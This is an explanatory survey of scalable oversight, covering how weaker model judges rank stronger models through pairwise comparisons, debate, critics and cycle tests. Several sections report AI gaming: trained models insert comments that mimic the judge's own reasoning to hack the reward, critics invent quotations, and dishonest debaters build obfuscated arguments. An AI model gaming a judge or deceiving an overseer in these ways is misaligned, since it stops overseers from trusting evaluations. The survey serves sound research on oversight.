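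The judge's errors cancel because they affect both models equally. A judge who is easily fooled by wrong answers is fooled as easily by A's as by B's, so the model with fewer wrong answers benefits less from these mistakes. This requires *c* to be the same whichever model is right, so the formula fails if the judge recognises B's correct answers more easily than A's.

Some wrong verdicts also do less damage than others. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out that reversing one verdict in a Bradley-Terry fit changes the log-likelihood by exactly the difference between the two models' log-strengths. The change is 0.23 for models 40 Elo points apart and 2.3 for models 400 points apart. Judges make most of their mistakes between models of similar strength, where a mistake barely affects the ranking. A judge's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its ranking, and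 an overseer with few known answers would learn more by using them to check verdicts between models that are far apart.

How large is *c* when the judge is weaker than the contestants? *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) offers some recent figures. Small models looked at pairs of solutions that a stronger model had written to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and a majority vote among several such judges decided each contest:

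| Problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2's solutions, judged by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 85.6% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 85.2% | 82.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 83.7% | 78.4% |
| Chess problems | 92.3% | 87.9% |

These shares are well above one-half, though they are lowest on the expert questions. The same model wrote both solutions, so the judges could not have been favouring one model's style. But the test ranked solutions rather than models, so it can't show whether *c* stays the same when the two answers come from different models.

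### Why comparing can beat marking

Errors can cancel in marking too. If a judge accepts a share *h* of correct answers and a share *f* of incorrect ones, a model with accuracy *p* receives an average mark of *f* + (*h* − *f*)*p*. More accurate models get higher marks as long as *h* is greater than *f* and both shares are the same for every model. This is largely why Gemma's rankings stayed accurate despite its generous marking. Since both methods can benefit from errors canceling, comparing would need some other advantage to explain the results with gpt-oss-20b.

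Seeing two conflicting answers likely helps a weak judge by warning it that at least one is wrong. A judge that sees a single plausible answer gets no such warning and must rely on its own knowledge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges grade other models' answers more accurately on questions they can answer correctly themselves. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b could correctly answer about one question in twenty.

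Comparing responses also picks up differences too small to change a score. *PersEvalBench* (2026) gave five model judges 403 pairs of responses. In each pair, only one response made proper use of what the user had said before. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the better one scored higher in 63% of pairs and the two tied in 36%. When they saw both together, they picked the better one 89% of the time. Separate scoring almost never ranked the worse response higher, so its main fault was the ties. Counting each tie as half right gives scoring 81%, which narrows the gap to eight points.

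A judge that has to pick a winner will pick one even when neither answer is better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score answers and compare them directly. Their average scores for the two sides did not differ significantly, but they still picked winners in the direct comparisons, and often picked a different one when asked again. Such reversals are less serious than a preference that stays the same each time.

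Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, looked for preferences of that kind. After a judge had chosen between two answers, they used another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judge then changed its verdict in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored the answers separately. In a second experiment, both answers followed the instructions equally well. The judges gave them equal scores 85–93% of the time when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties.

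Tripathi and colleagues recommend choosing between the methods according to the data and the purpose of the evaluation. Their results conflict less with Remeli and Hardt's than they seem to. Tripathi and colleagues made only one of the two answers more assertive, and much of the effect should have cancelled if they had changed both. Remeli and Hardt ranked models that no one had tuned to their judge's preferences, and any difference in assertiveness between those models was evidently too small, or too closely tied to accuracy, to change the ranking much. An overseer who suspects that one model has learned to sound convincing has reason to score each answer separately as well.

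### When neither answer is better

About 58% of Remeli and Hardt's pairs were not discriminative, meaning both answers were right or both were wrong. If the judge had chosen at random in these cases, they would have added only noise. But when Remeli and Hardt ranked the models on these pairs alone, the ranking misordered only 16% of pairs of models, compared with 10% for the full set. The more accurate model tended to win even when its answer was no more correct than the other model's.

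One reason is that weaker models often don't stop after answering the question. They repeat the final sentence, or make up a new question in the same format and answer that too. Remeli and Hardt call this "echo" and found it in 65% of the answers on BBH. GPT-4o never did it, while Qwen3-0.6B did it 98% of the time. In nearly half of the non-discriminative pairs, exactly one of the two answers had an echo.

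To test whether the judge was reacting to the repetition itself, they took 500 BBH pairs in which neither answer had an echo and added one by appending the question and answer three more times. The judge, o3, had originally preferred the first answer 65% of the time. That fell to 29% when the echo was in the first answer and rose to 81% when it was in the second. The content of the answers had not changed, so the repetition must have caused the difference.

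The echo made no measurable difference in discriminative pairs. Remeli and Hardt infer that the judge relies on correctness when one answer is right. But the experiment included only 108 discriminative pairs, so an effect of up to 21 percentage points remains possible. It also used their strongest judge. A weak judge often can't tell which answer is correct, so it may rely on repetition in those pairs too.

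Repetition helped the ranking because it happened to correlate with low accuracy. A developer could remove it by cutting off each output after the final answer, and the model would win more comparisons without getting any more questions right. Developers who train models to win could similarly manipulate any other cue that correlates with accuracy. Remeli and Hardt did not test models optimised to win comparisons, and they name this as a question for further work.

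A judge's small preferences on non-discriminative pairs can outweigh a real difference in accuracy. If the models above that are right on 50% and 30% of questions succeed independently, half of all pairs are non-discriminative. With *c* = 0.6, the less accurate model ranks higher if the judge prefers it in more than 54% of those pairs. With *c* = 0.9, the threshold is 66%. Style can therefore overturn a weak judge's ranking much more easily than a strong judge's.

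Removing non-discriminative pairs, where both answers are right or both are wrong, makes the ranking more accurate and harder to game. With only discriminative pairs, Kendall's distance fell from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BBH. An overseer can't identify every non-discriminative pair without the answer key, but it can drop any pair in which the two models give the same final answer.

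### When the contestants are newer than the judge

An overseer usually has to rank new models with the help of older ones. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, Hamada, Yeon and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation with past releases. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used one of the strongest models from each half-year to judge models from the next. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem, one by a new model and one by an older model, and said which came from the more capable model. Both solutions were always correct, so every pair was non-discriminative by design.

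The older models' capability was already known from harder questions. Hamada and colleagues used contests among the older models to work out how the judge's preferences related to capability, then used contests between old and new models to estimate the new models' capability. They checked these estimates against the new models' results on the harder questions, which the judge never saw. The capability scale ran from about −4.5 for the weakest model in the study to 2.1 for the strongest. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26 when the judge compared solutions and 1.01 when it scored them one at a time. Giving every new model the average of the older ones produced an error of 1.37.

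The error from comparing answers did not grow as a new model's lead over the strongest older model increased, whereas the errors of the other methods did. That is encouraging for overseers whose best judge is less capable than the new models. But an error of 0.26 means that a typical estimate was off by about 0.5, roughly the whole spread in scientific ability among the early-2026 models. The judges also never compared two new models directly. The results are therefore better evidence that an old judge can tell how far new models have advanced on old ones than that it can rank the new ones against each other.

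The method failed on the first openly available reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. These models write out long chains of thought before answering, and they were much better at mathematics than earlier models. Judges from late 2024 placed them 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for ordinary models released in the same period. Hiding the chains of thought from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37. The features that had distinguished capable models until then apparently no longer did so reliably.

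Older judges and reference models also did worse. In science, the error for early-2026 models was 0.25 with references and judges from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. Estimating older models' ability from newer ones was just as inaccurate across the same gap, so the error seems to come from differences between the models, regardless of which is stronger. An overseer should therefore replace the judge often and keep some strong, recent models of known ability in the pool. Hamada and colleagues found that removing strong references did much more harm than removing weak ones.

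Correct solutions also carry less information when the questions are too easy. Hamada and colleagues counted a question as solved if the three strongest older models got it right. When they kept only questions that every model had solved, the error from comparing rose from 19% to 49% of the error from using the average. In science, comparing was no better than using the average. On coding and cybersecurity tasks, where a solution is a long record of actions, comparing still worked well.

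More verdicts did not always improve the estimates. In mathematics in early 2026, the estimates got worse as the judge saw more solutions, and they did not recover. Hamada and colleagues attribute this to systematic errors that build up instead of averaging out.

One of their examples shows what such an error could look like. Two models correctly answered a physics question about the possible energies of a quantum system. The weaker one relied on a standard result. The stronger one derived the result, but wrongly stated that the squares of +1 and −1 add up to 1. The judge preferred the stronger model's solution regardless of which was shown first, and praised its rigour. It chose the more capable model because its solution contained a derivation, even though the derivation was flawed. A model that had learned to write impressive derivations without being able to do the physics could have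 won in the same way.

### Tasks with no answer key

All of Remeli and Hardt's questions have a right answer, so their results don't show whether comparisons would rank models equally well on tasks like writing or giving advice, where researchers usually have only human preferences to check against.

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, ran that check for the 20 models with the most contests in a set of recent Chatbot Arena votes. Seven model judges agreed with individual human verdicts only slightly more often than chance, scoring between 0.11 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers scored just 0.2 when they voted on some of the contests themselves. Yet the judges' rankings of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.67 to 0.78, as expected if many of the disagreements cancel out.

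The ranking from a small judge with 9 billion parameters had a 0.75 correlation with the human visitors' ranking. A related judge with 122 billion parameters reached 0.69, although it agreed with people more often on individual contests. With only 20 closely matched models, the margins of error run from about 0.3 or 0.4 to 0.9, too wide to show whether the judge's size matters. Even a high correlation would only show that the judge favors the same models as the visitors do. If those models are better at the task than the visitors, the same things may mislead both the judge and the visitors.

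### When every contestant is wrong

The formula for A's win rate depends only on the difference between the two models' accuracies. Two models that are right 90% and 70% of the time therefore produce the same win rate and the same gap in ratings as two that are right 30% and 10% of the time. Remeli and Hardt say that their method "does not detect collective incompetence". On SimpleQA, even the best contestant was wrong on almost half of the questions it attempted, and an overseer could not have learned this from the ratings.

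Collecting more verdicts or using a more accurate judge would not remove this limit, because each verdict is only about which of two answers is better. If the pool included a model known to be right 30% of the time, an overseer could tell that a contestant is more accurate than that model, but would also need to know *c* to tell how much more accurate.

The problem is worst on questions that nearly every contestant gets wrong in the same way. When two models make the same mistake, comparing their answers gives no information about either. If only one makes it, a judge who shares the misconception will vote against the other. On such questions *c* is below one-half, and the better-informed model loses rating points. A few such questions make little difference to a ranking based on thousands of ordinary ones. But a new model that surpasses the others may do so largely on questions that they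 and the judge all get wrong, and in that case its rating would understate its lead.

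## Having models debate before a weak judge

Debate gives each model a reason to point out mistakes the judge has missed, but ratings fitted to debate verdicts measure how often each model persuades the judge. A model could earn a high rating by defending either correct or wrong answers well. Researchers have therefore asked whether the debater who wins more is also the one whose debates lead the judge to the truth.

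### Rating each debater on both sides

Akbir Khan and colleagues developed a way to measure this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each question has a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and the researchers assign one to each debater. After the debate, the two swap answers and argue the question again, so neither gains overall from being assigned the easier answer.

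Averaging over both assignments gives each debater an ordinary Elo rating, which requires no answer key. Researchers who have the key can also calculate a rating *C* for arguing the correct answer and a rating *I* for arguing the incorrect one. If A defends the correct answer against B, then

```
P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((I(B) − C(A)) / 400))
```

The difference *C* − *I* is the advantage a debater gets from arguing for the correct answer. It determines the judge's accuracy when a model debates a copy of itself, because the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins.

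An invented example shows why the ordinary rating isn't enough. Model A has a *C* of 1600 and an *I* of 1400, while model B has 1650 for both. B wins about 69% of its debates with A, so it ranks first. But a judge who hears two copies of A debate picks the right answer 76% of the time, because A has a 200-point advantage of truth. B has no such advantage, so a judge who hears two copies of B picks the right answer only half the time.

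Khan and colleagues also tried to stop debaters from winning for irrelevant reasons. The model judges read every debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped. Because these judges favour longer arguments, each debater could write only 150 words in each of three rounds. The debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations, which kept debaters from inventing evidence.

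### When the judge lacks information

Ansh Radhakrishnan ran an early test in 2023, using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Training made the debaters win more often, but the judge became no more accurate.

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question a few months later and found a clear gain. They built twenty debaters from four language models, some by having a model write several drafts of an argument and keeping the most persuasive. Models were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The judge's accuracy therefore rose with the debaters' ratings. The most persuasive debaters produced these results:

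| Judge | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In *consultancy*, a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. But the debate researcher Julian Michael, in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, attributes part of this result to a judge that believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Since consultants argue for the wrong answer in half the cases, a judge that always believes them is right only half the time. Comparing debate with unaided judges therefore gives better evidence for debate than comparing it with consultancy.

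Later work on hidden stories mostly agreed with Khan and colleagues. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found a smaller gain from using stronger debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates against itself, which raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Radhakrishnan had not seen this effect.

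### When the judge lacks ability

The DeepMind researchers also tested debate on mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate did slightly better than consultancy, but only one of four judges did better with debate than unaided. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Other researchers repeated the test with 100 school mathematics questions, seven debaters and four judges, and found the same pattern. In their test, the ranking of the debaters depended on the judge. Both GPT judges ranked the small model Llama2-7B last, but neither Llama judge did.

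The judge lacks information in one kind of test and ability in the other. When the judge can't see a story, one verified quotation may settle the question, because the judge understands it as well as the debaters do. When the judge can see a proof but can't follow it, quoting the faulty line won't help unless the opponent can also explain the fault in terms the judge understands.

Overseers of superhuman models will often lack the ability to tell whether a proof or program is correct, even with all of it in front of them. Some will also lack information, for example because a program is too long to read, and debate could then direct them to the right line. But the 76% and 88% accuracies come from judges who couldn't see the story, so they are weak evidence of how well debate would work for a judge who has read everything and still doesn't understand it.

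### When a critic helps

More recent models have produced better results on questions where nothing is hidden. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution and a second copy of the model act as critic. The critic said whether it agreed and why, and then both could respond. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

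Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later extended the test to mathematics and gave the difference in the judge's accuracy between debate and consultancy:

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 | 5.0 to 17.5 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +10.9 | 4.2 to 17.6 |
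| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 | 1.0 to 4.1 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 | 1.8 to 8.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | −0.5 to 3.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 | 5.2 to 9.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 | −0.4 to 3.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | −2.2 to 3.4 |

The logic puzzles are the most encouraging case because debate helped the judge despite a wide gap in ability. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, could solve only 12.5% of them by itself, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

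Based on the five logic and programming pairings, Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairings that improved, and both failed for the other two. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict on a programming problem without a critic, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and they can't show whether either condition would be enough alone.

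Even the judges that improved may have done little independent checking. Qwen3.5-35B had a recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, since critics make more mistakes on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues concede that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view. If so, the verdicts are about as reliable as the critic, and the overseer needs another reason to trust the critic.

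The critic's opening statement produced almost all the benefit. On the three pairings that improved, removing the later exchanges left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. Debate's gain over consultancy is also partly due to consultancy being a poor baseline. For gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge scored 0.68 after consultancy and 0.75 after debate, but it also scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only offset that effect.

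Those scores are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. In a comment, another researcher objected that this measure favours debate because balanced guessing scores higher. Suppose half the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. One accepts half the solutions and scores 0.50, while the other accepts 90% and scores about 0.40, although both are right half the time. Judges accept more solutions after consultancy than after debate, so debate could score higher without giving the judge any useful information.

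Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating how much random judges with the same acceptance rates would gain. On programming with the larger Qwen models, the gain would be about 1 point, compared with the 14 points they had measured. The table also shows accuracy gains, which are smaller but don't depend on macro-F1.

The commenter also objected that the format isn't adversarial, since the critic may agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues accept this description. So their results show that a second opinion can help a weak judge, but not that the judge would avoid being misled if both models were arguing to win. To rank models with this format, an overseer could have the same critic review every model's solutions and count how many the judge accepts.

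### Human judges and cooperating models

Human judges may use a debate differently from model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology for human judges with no expertise in them. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again.

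Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The two groups started ten points apart, so their gains are hard to compare. Debate still finished nine points ahead, but 57.6% is low for a choice between two statements. Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. In a pooled sample that included judges who later discussed the question in groups, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% among those at least 85% confident.

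When the judges' votes were combined, with more weight for confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving their final answer did not improve accuracy. An overseer with several human judges is therefore better off collecting their verdicts separately, which also suits fitting a Bradley-Terry model.

Debate had a less consistent effect on model judges that had no assigned beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. These judges already answered most questions correctly without debate, which left fewer wrong answers for debate to fix and more right ones it could overturn.

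Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked whether the models should be opponents at all. They took difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In their method, the models look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Their average accuracy was:

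| How the judge received help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate looks far better than no help, but the debaters had already narrowed the choice to two answers, so picking one at random would have been right half the time. The table therefore gives a rough estimate of *c*, the judge's accuracy on discriminative pairs, though the judge could also choose an answer that neither model had proposed. The more accurate model was right in about 65% of these disagreements. If *c* were near 49%, debate would rate the two models about equal. If it were 57%, the more accurate model would win about 52% of the disagreements, assuming that the judge recognises both models' correct answers equally well. An overseer trying to rank these models would have done better to read their arguments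 separately than to have them debate.

Disagreement resolution worked mainly because the models themselves agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted that answer almost every time. An overseer who always followed the more accurate model would have done slightly better, with 64.6% accuracy. Disagreement resolution also lost its advantage over debate when the judges were stronger. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest.

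The method doesn't determine a winner, so it can't directly rank models. Counting concessions wouldn't solve this, because the count would partly measure how readily each model changes its answer, even when that answer is right. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its moves, and more than a third of all its moves were from the right answer to the wrong one.

### Debaters trained to win

Remeli and Hardt left open what happens to pairwise comparisons when models train to win them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward and the correct answers only for measurement. When the judge saw one solution at a time, it gradually lost its ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, because the model had learned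 to insert comments that looked like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, the model did this about 90% of the time. When the judge compared two solutions, the model learned to exploit it even faster.

Adding a critic, trained along with the model, kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when it was trained on the correct answers. With debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because overseers without ground truth can't tell when the peak has passed.

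Critics can exploit a judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply to the critic restored most of the lost accuracy. Rebuttals may therefore matter more against critics trained to win than against the untrained critics that Elasky and colleagues tested.

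Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same problem in 2026 without training a model. It generated 50 solutions to each question and favoured those that a weak judge rated highest. On programming questions, stronger selection raised the win rate and lowered accuracy, but adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. On logic puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference on average. The test used only 28 questions, but it shows that a higher win rate can accompany either better or worse answers, depending on the task.

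These results limit what rankings built from debates can show about capability. If only one developer trains its model against a judge similar to the overseer's, that model may win more debates without having become more capable. Kenton and colleagues also found that, although a critic could learn to recognise the truth, training it on correct verdicts was slow to teach it to convince the judge. A model that can identify the right solution may therefore rank below one that is more persuasive.

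### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob wins by saying which half of the range contains Alice's mistake. A dishonest debater can choose an argument whose mistake nobody can locate. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains one. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false. He would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. He has to pick an interval at random, and he will probably pick one about which Alice is right. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments also arose in early debate experiments.

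*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob give each claim a probability of being true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. Suppose she makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each claim a probability of 90%. If Alice bets that one is more likely than that, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average she no longer gains anything from a flaw she can't locate.

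They prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average reward close to what she earns by answering the original question correctly. Bob's strategy needs limited extra computation if each step contains only a few claims. An honest Alice can also secure a positive reward if she can answer every claim and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the claims' probabilities change the conclusion only slightly. A conclusion that rests on two-thirds of many studies is fairly stable, but a long chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is much less so. A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition of stability after some of the researchers found an error in the original theorem.

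The method therefore guards against hidden flaws, but in doing so it rejects some correct arguments. An overseer who used it to rank models could underrate one whose best arguments were long and delicate. The theorem also proves only that Bob has a good strategy. It doesn't show how to train a real model to find it.

### Persuasion as a skill of its own

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) turns question-answering benchmarks into debates. One model's accuracy rose from 50% to 82% after training on the test questions, but it debated worse. Debate can therefore reveal that a model has memorised answers. But knowing an answer and defending it are different skills, so a debate rating can also place a model with more correct answers below one that argues better.

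Models also argue more persuasively for positions they believe, as Carro's team reported in *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). The advantage that Khan and colleagues measured for debaters assigned the correct answer may therefore come partly from those debaters believing it. Truth and belief coincide when debaters have read the story and know the answer. On a question that most models get wrong, the debater assigned the correct answer would be arguing against its own belief, and the advantage could reverse.

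Models are now also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and prepared in advance. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the models' average. In a separate test with real money, compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a model increased charitable donations more than three times as much as talking to a professional fundraiser did.

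Much of this advantage came from how much information the models supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the models to human typing speeds and messages of about 50 words, that number fell to 12, and the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across all groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

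These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because no opponent challenged false claims, and the main studies concerned policies rather than questions with a known answer. They don't show that the wrong side would win a debate, but they give an overseer good reason to limit the length of arguments, since an opponent who has to answer 37 claims may not reach the false one. However, Kenton and colleagues warn that a critic held to 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle error, which is the kind a weak judge most needs explained.

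## Testing the verdicts for cycles

Comparing answers and judging debates both produce a table of wins, and a Bradley-Terry fit will turn almost any such table into a ranking. It does so even when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although no ranking can match all three results. An overseer can check for such cycles using only the verdicts, without ground truth.

### What a ranking requires of the win rates

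Preferences are *transitive* if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Judges waver, so statisticians apply the idea to win rates. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, give three standards for how often A must then beat C. The Bradley-Terry formula is stricter than any of them:

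| Standard | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate transitivity | At least 60%, the lower of the two rates |
| Strong transitivity | At least 70%, the higher of the two rates |
| Bradley-Terry formula | 78% |

A cycle in the win rates violates even weak transitivity. The Bradley-Terry formula requires strong transitivity and also determines A's exact win rate against C. A's odds of beating C must equal its odds of beating B times B's odds of beating C, which here is 7/3 × 3/2, or 3.5 to 1.

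Strong transitivity matters even to an overseer who wants only the order of the models. When it holds and model A beats model B, A also does at least as well as B against every opponent, so the order is the same whichever opponent the overseer uses to compare them. When only weak transitivity holds, a consistent order still exists, but two models can swap places when the overseer compares them using a different opponent.

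### How a judge produces cycles

A judge can produce a cycle by weighing different qualities in different contests. Suppose it goes by accuracy in a third of contests, by clarity in a third and by brevity in the rest, and the models rank as follows:

| Quality | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, so it wins two-thirds of their contests. In the same way, B wins two-thirds of its contests with C, and C wins two-thirds of its contests with A. The verdicts form a cycle even though the judge is consistent about each quality. Condorcet described the same effect in elections in 1785, with voters in place of qualities.

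Cycles can also come from the contestants, when each model's strategy beats the next one's, which a later section covers. But a cycle among three fixed answers to one question must come from the judge, because no answer reacts to another. Over many questions, even a perfectly consistent judge can produce a cycle in the win rates. If the rows of the table were three subjects instead of three qualities, each model would beat the next on two subjects out of three. An overseer who wants to test the judge should therefore count cycles question by question.

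### Counting cycles

The three pairwise verdicts on three models can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles. A judge who decided by coin toss would therefore produce cycles in 25% of trios.

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a quick way to count cycles among trios of models in 1940. Every trio without a cycle contains exactly one model that beat the other two. A model with *w* wins beat both of the others in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 trios, so adding up this number for every model gives the number of trios without a cycle. If five models have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8. Five models form ten trios, so two of them are cycles.

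The overseer doesn't need to compare every pair of models to estimate how common cycles are. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) that if the pairs are chosen at random, the cycle rate among trios whose three pairs have all been compared is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all trios. With 20 models and 40% of the pairs compared, about 73 of the 1,140 trios can be used.

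Some cycles occur by chance even when the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right. With one verdict per pair,

```
P(cycle) = P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A)
         + P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C)
```

This gives a cycle rate of 18% for the models with strengths 2, 1 and 0.5 in the first section, and 1.6% for three models spaced 400 Elo points apart. An overseer can therefore learn little about the judge from a raw cycle rate without also knowing how far apart the contestants are. To account for this, the overseer can fit the strengths, calculate the expected number of cycles from them, and check whether the actual number is clearly higher.

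### Splitting the table into a ranking and a cycle

Counting treats a 51% win rate and a 99% win rate alike. A finer method works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of each pair equal the difference between two strengths, so they cancel when added around a loop:

```
(sA − sB) + (sB − sC) + (sC − sA) = 0
```

Suppose the log-odds are 1.0 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. They add up to 1.8 instead of zero. Dividing this surplus equally among the three pairs gives each a cyclic part of 0.6, and a ranking can explain what is left:

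| Pair | Win rate | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B over C | 65% | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| C over A | 55% | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The ranking part puts A 0.4 above both B and C, or about 70 Elo points. The squared values add up to 0.32 for the ranking part and 1.08 for the cyclic part, so the cycle accounts for 77% of the total. The ranking puts A first even though C beats A 55% of the time.

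A Bradley-Terry fit to the same win rates puts A about 62 points ahead of B and 65 ahead of C. The two sets of ratings differ slightly because a fit to wins and losses need not recover the ranking part exactly, as Okahara and colleagues warn. Neither set shows the cycle.

This method can detect a problem with fewer contests than counting needs. With 100 contests per pair, the sum around the loop would be 1.8, give or take 0.7, which is clearly not zero. But C's win rate against A would be 55%, give or take 10 points, so the overseer still couldn't tell from counting whether C beats A.

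The same calculation extends to any number of models. If every pair has met, a model's strength in the ranking part is the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of models. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), an early source for this method, also separates cycles within trios from longer cycles that can't be broken down into trios whose members have all met each other. If most of the inconsistency is within trios, the order of closely ranked models is unreliable, but the order of widely separated ones can usually be trusted.

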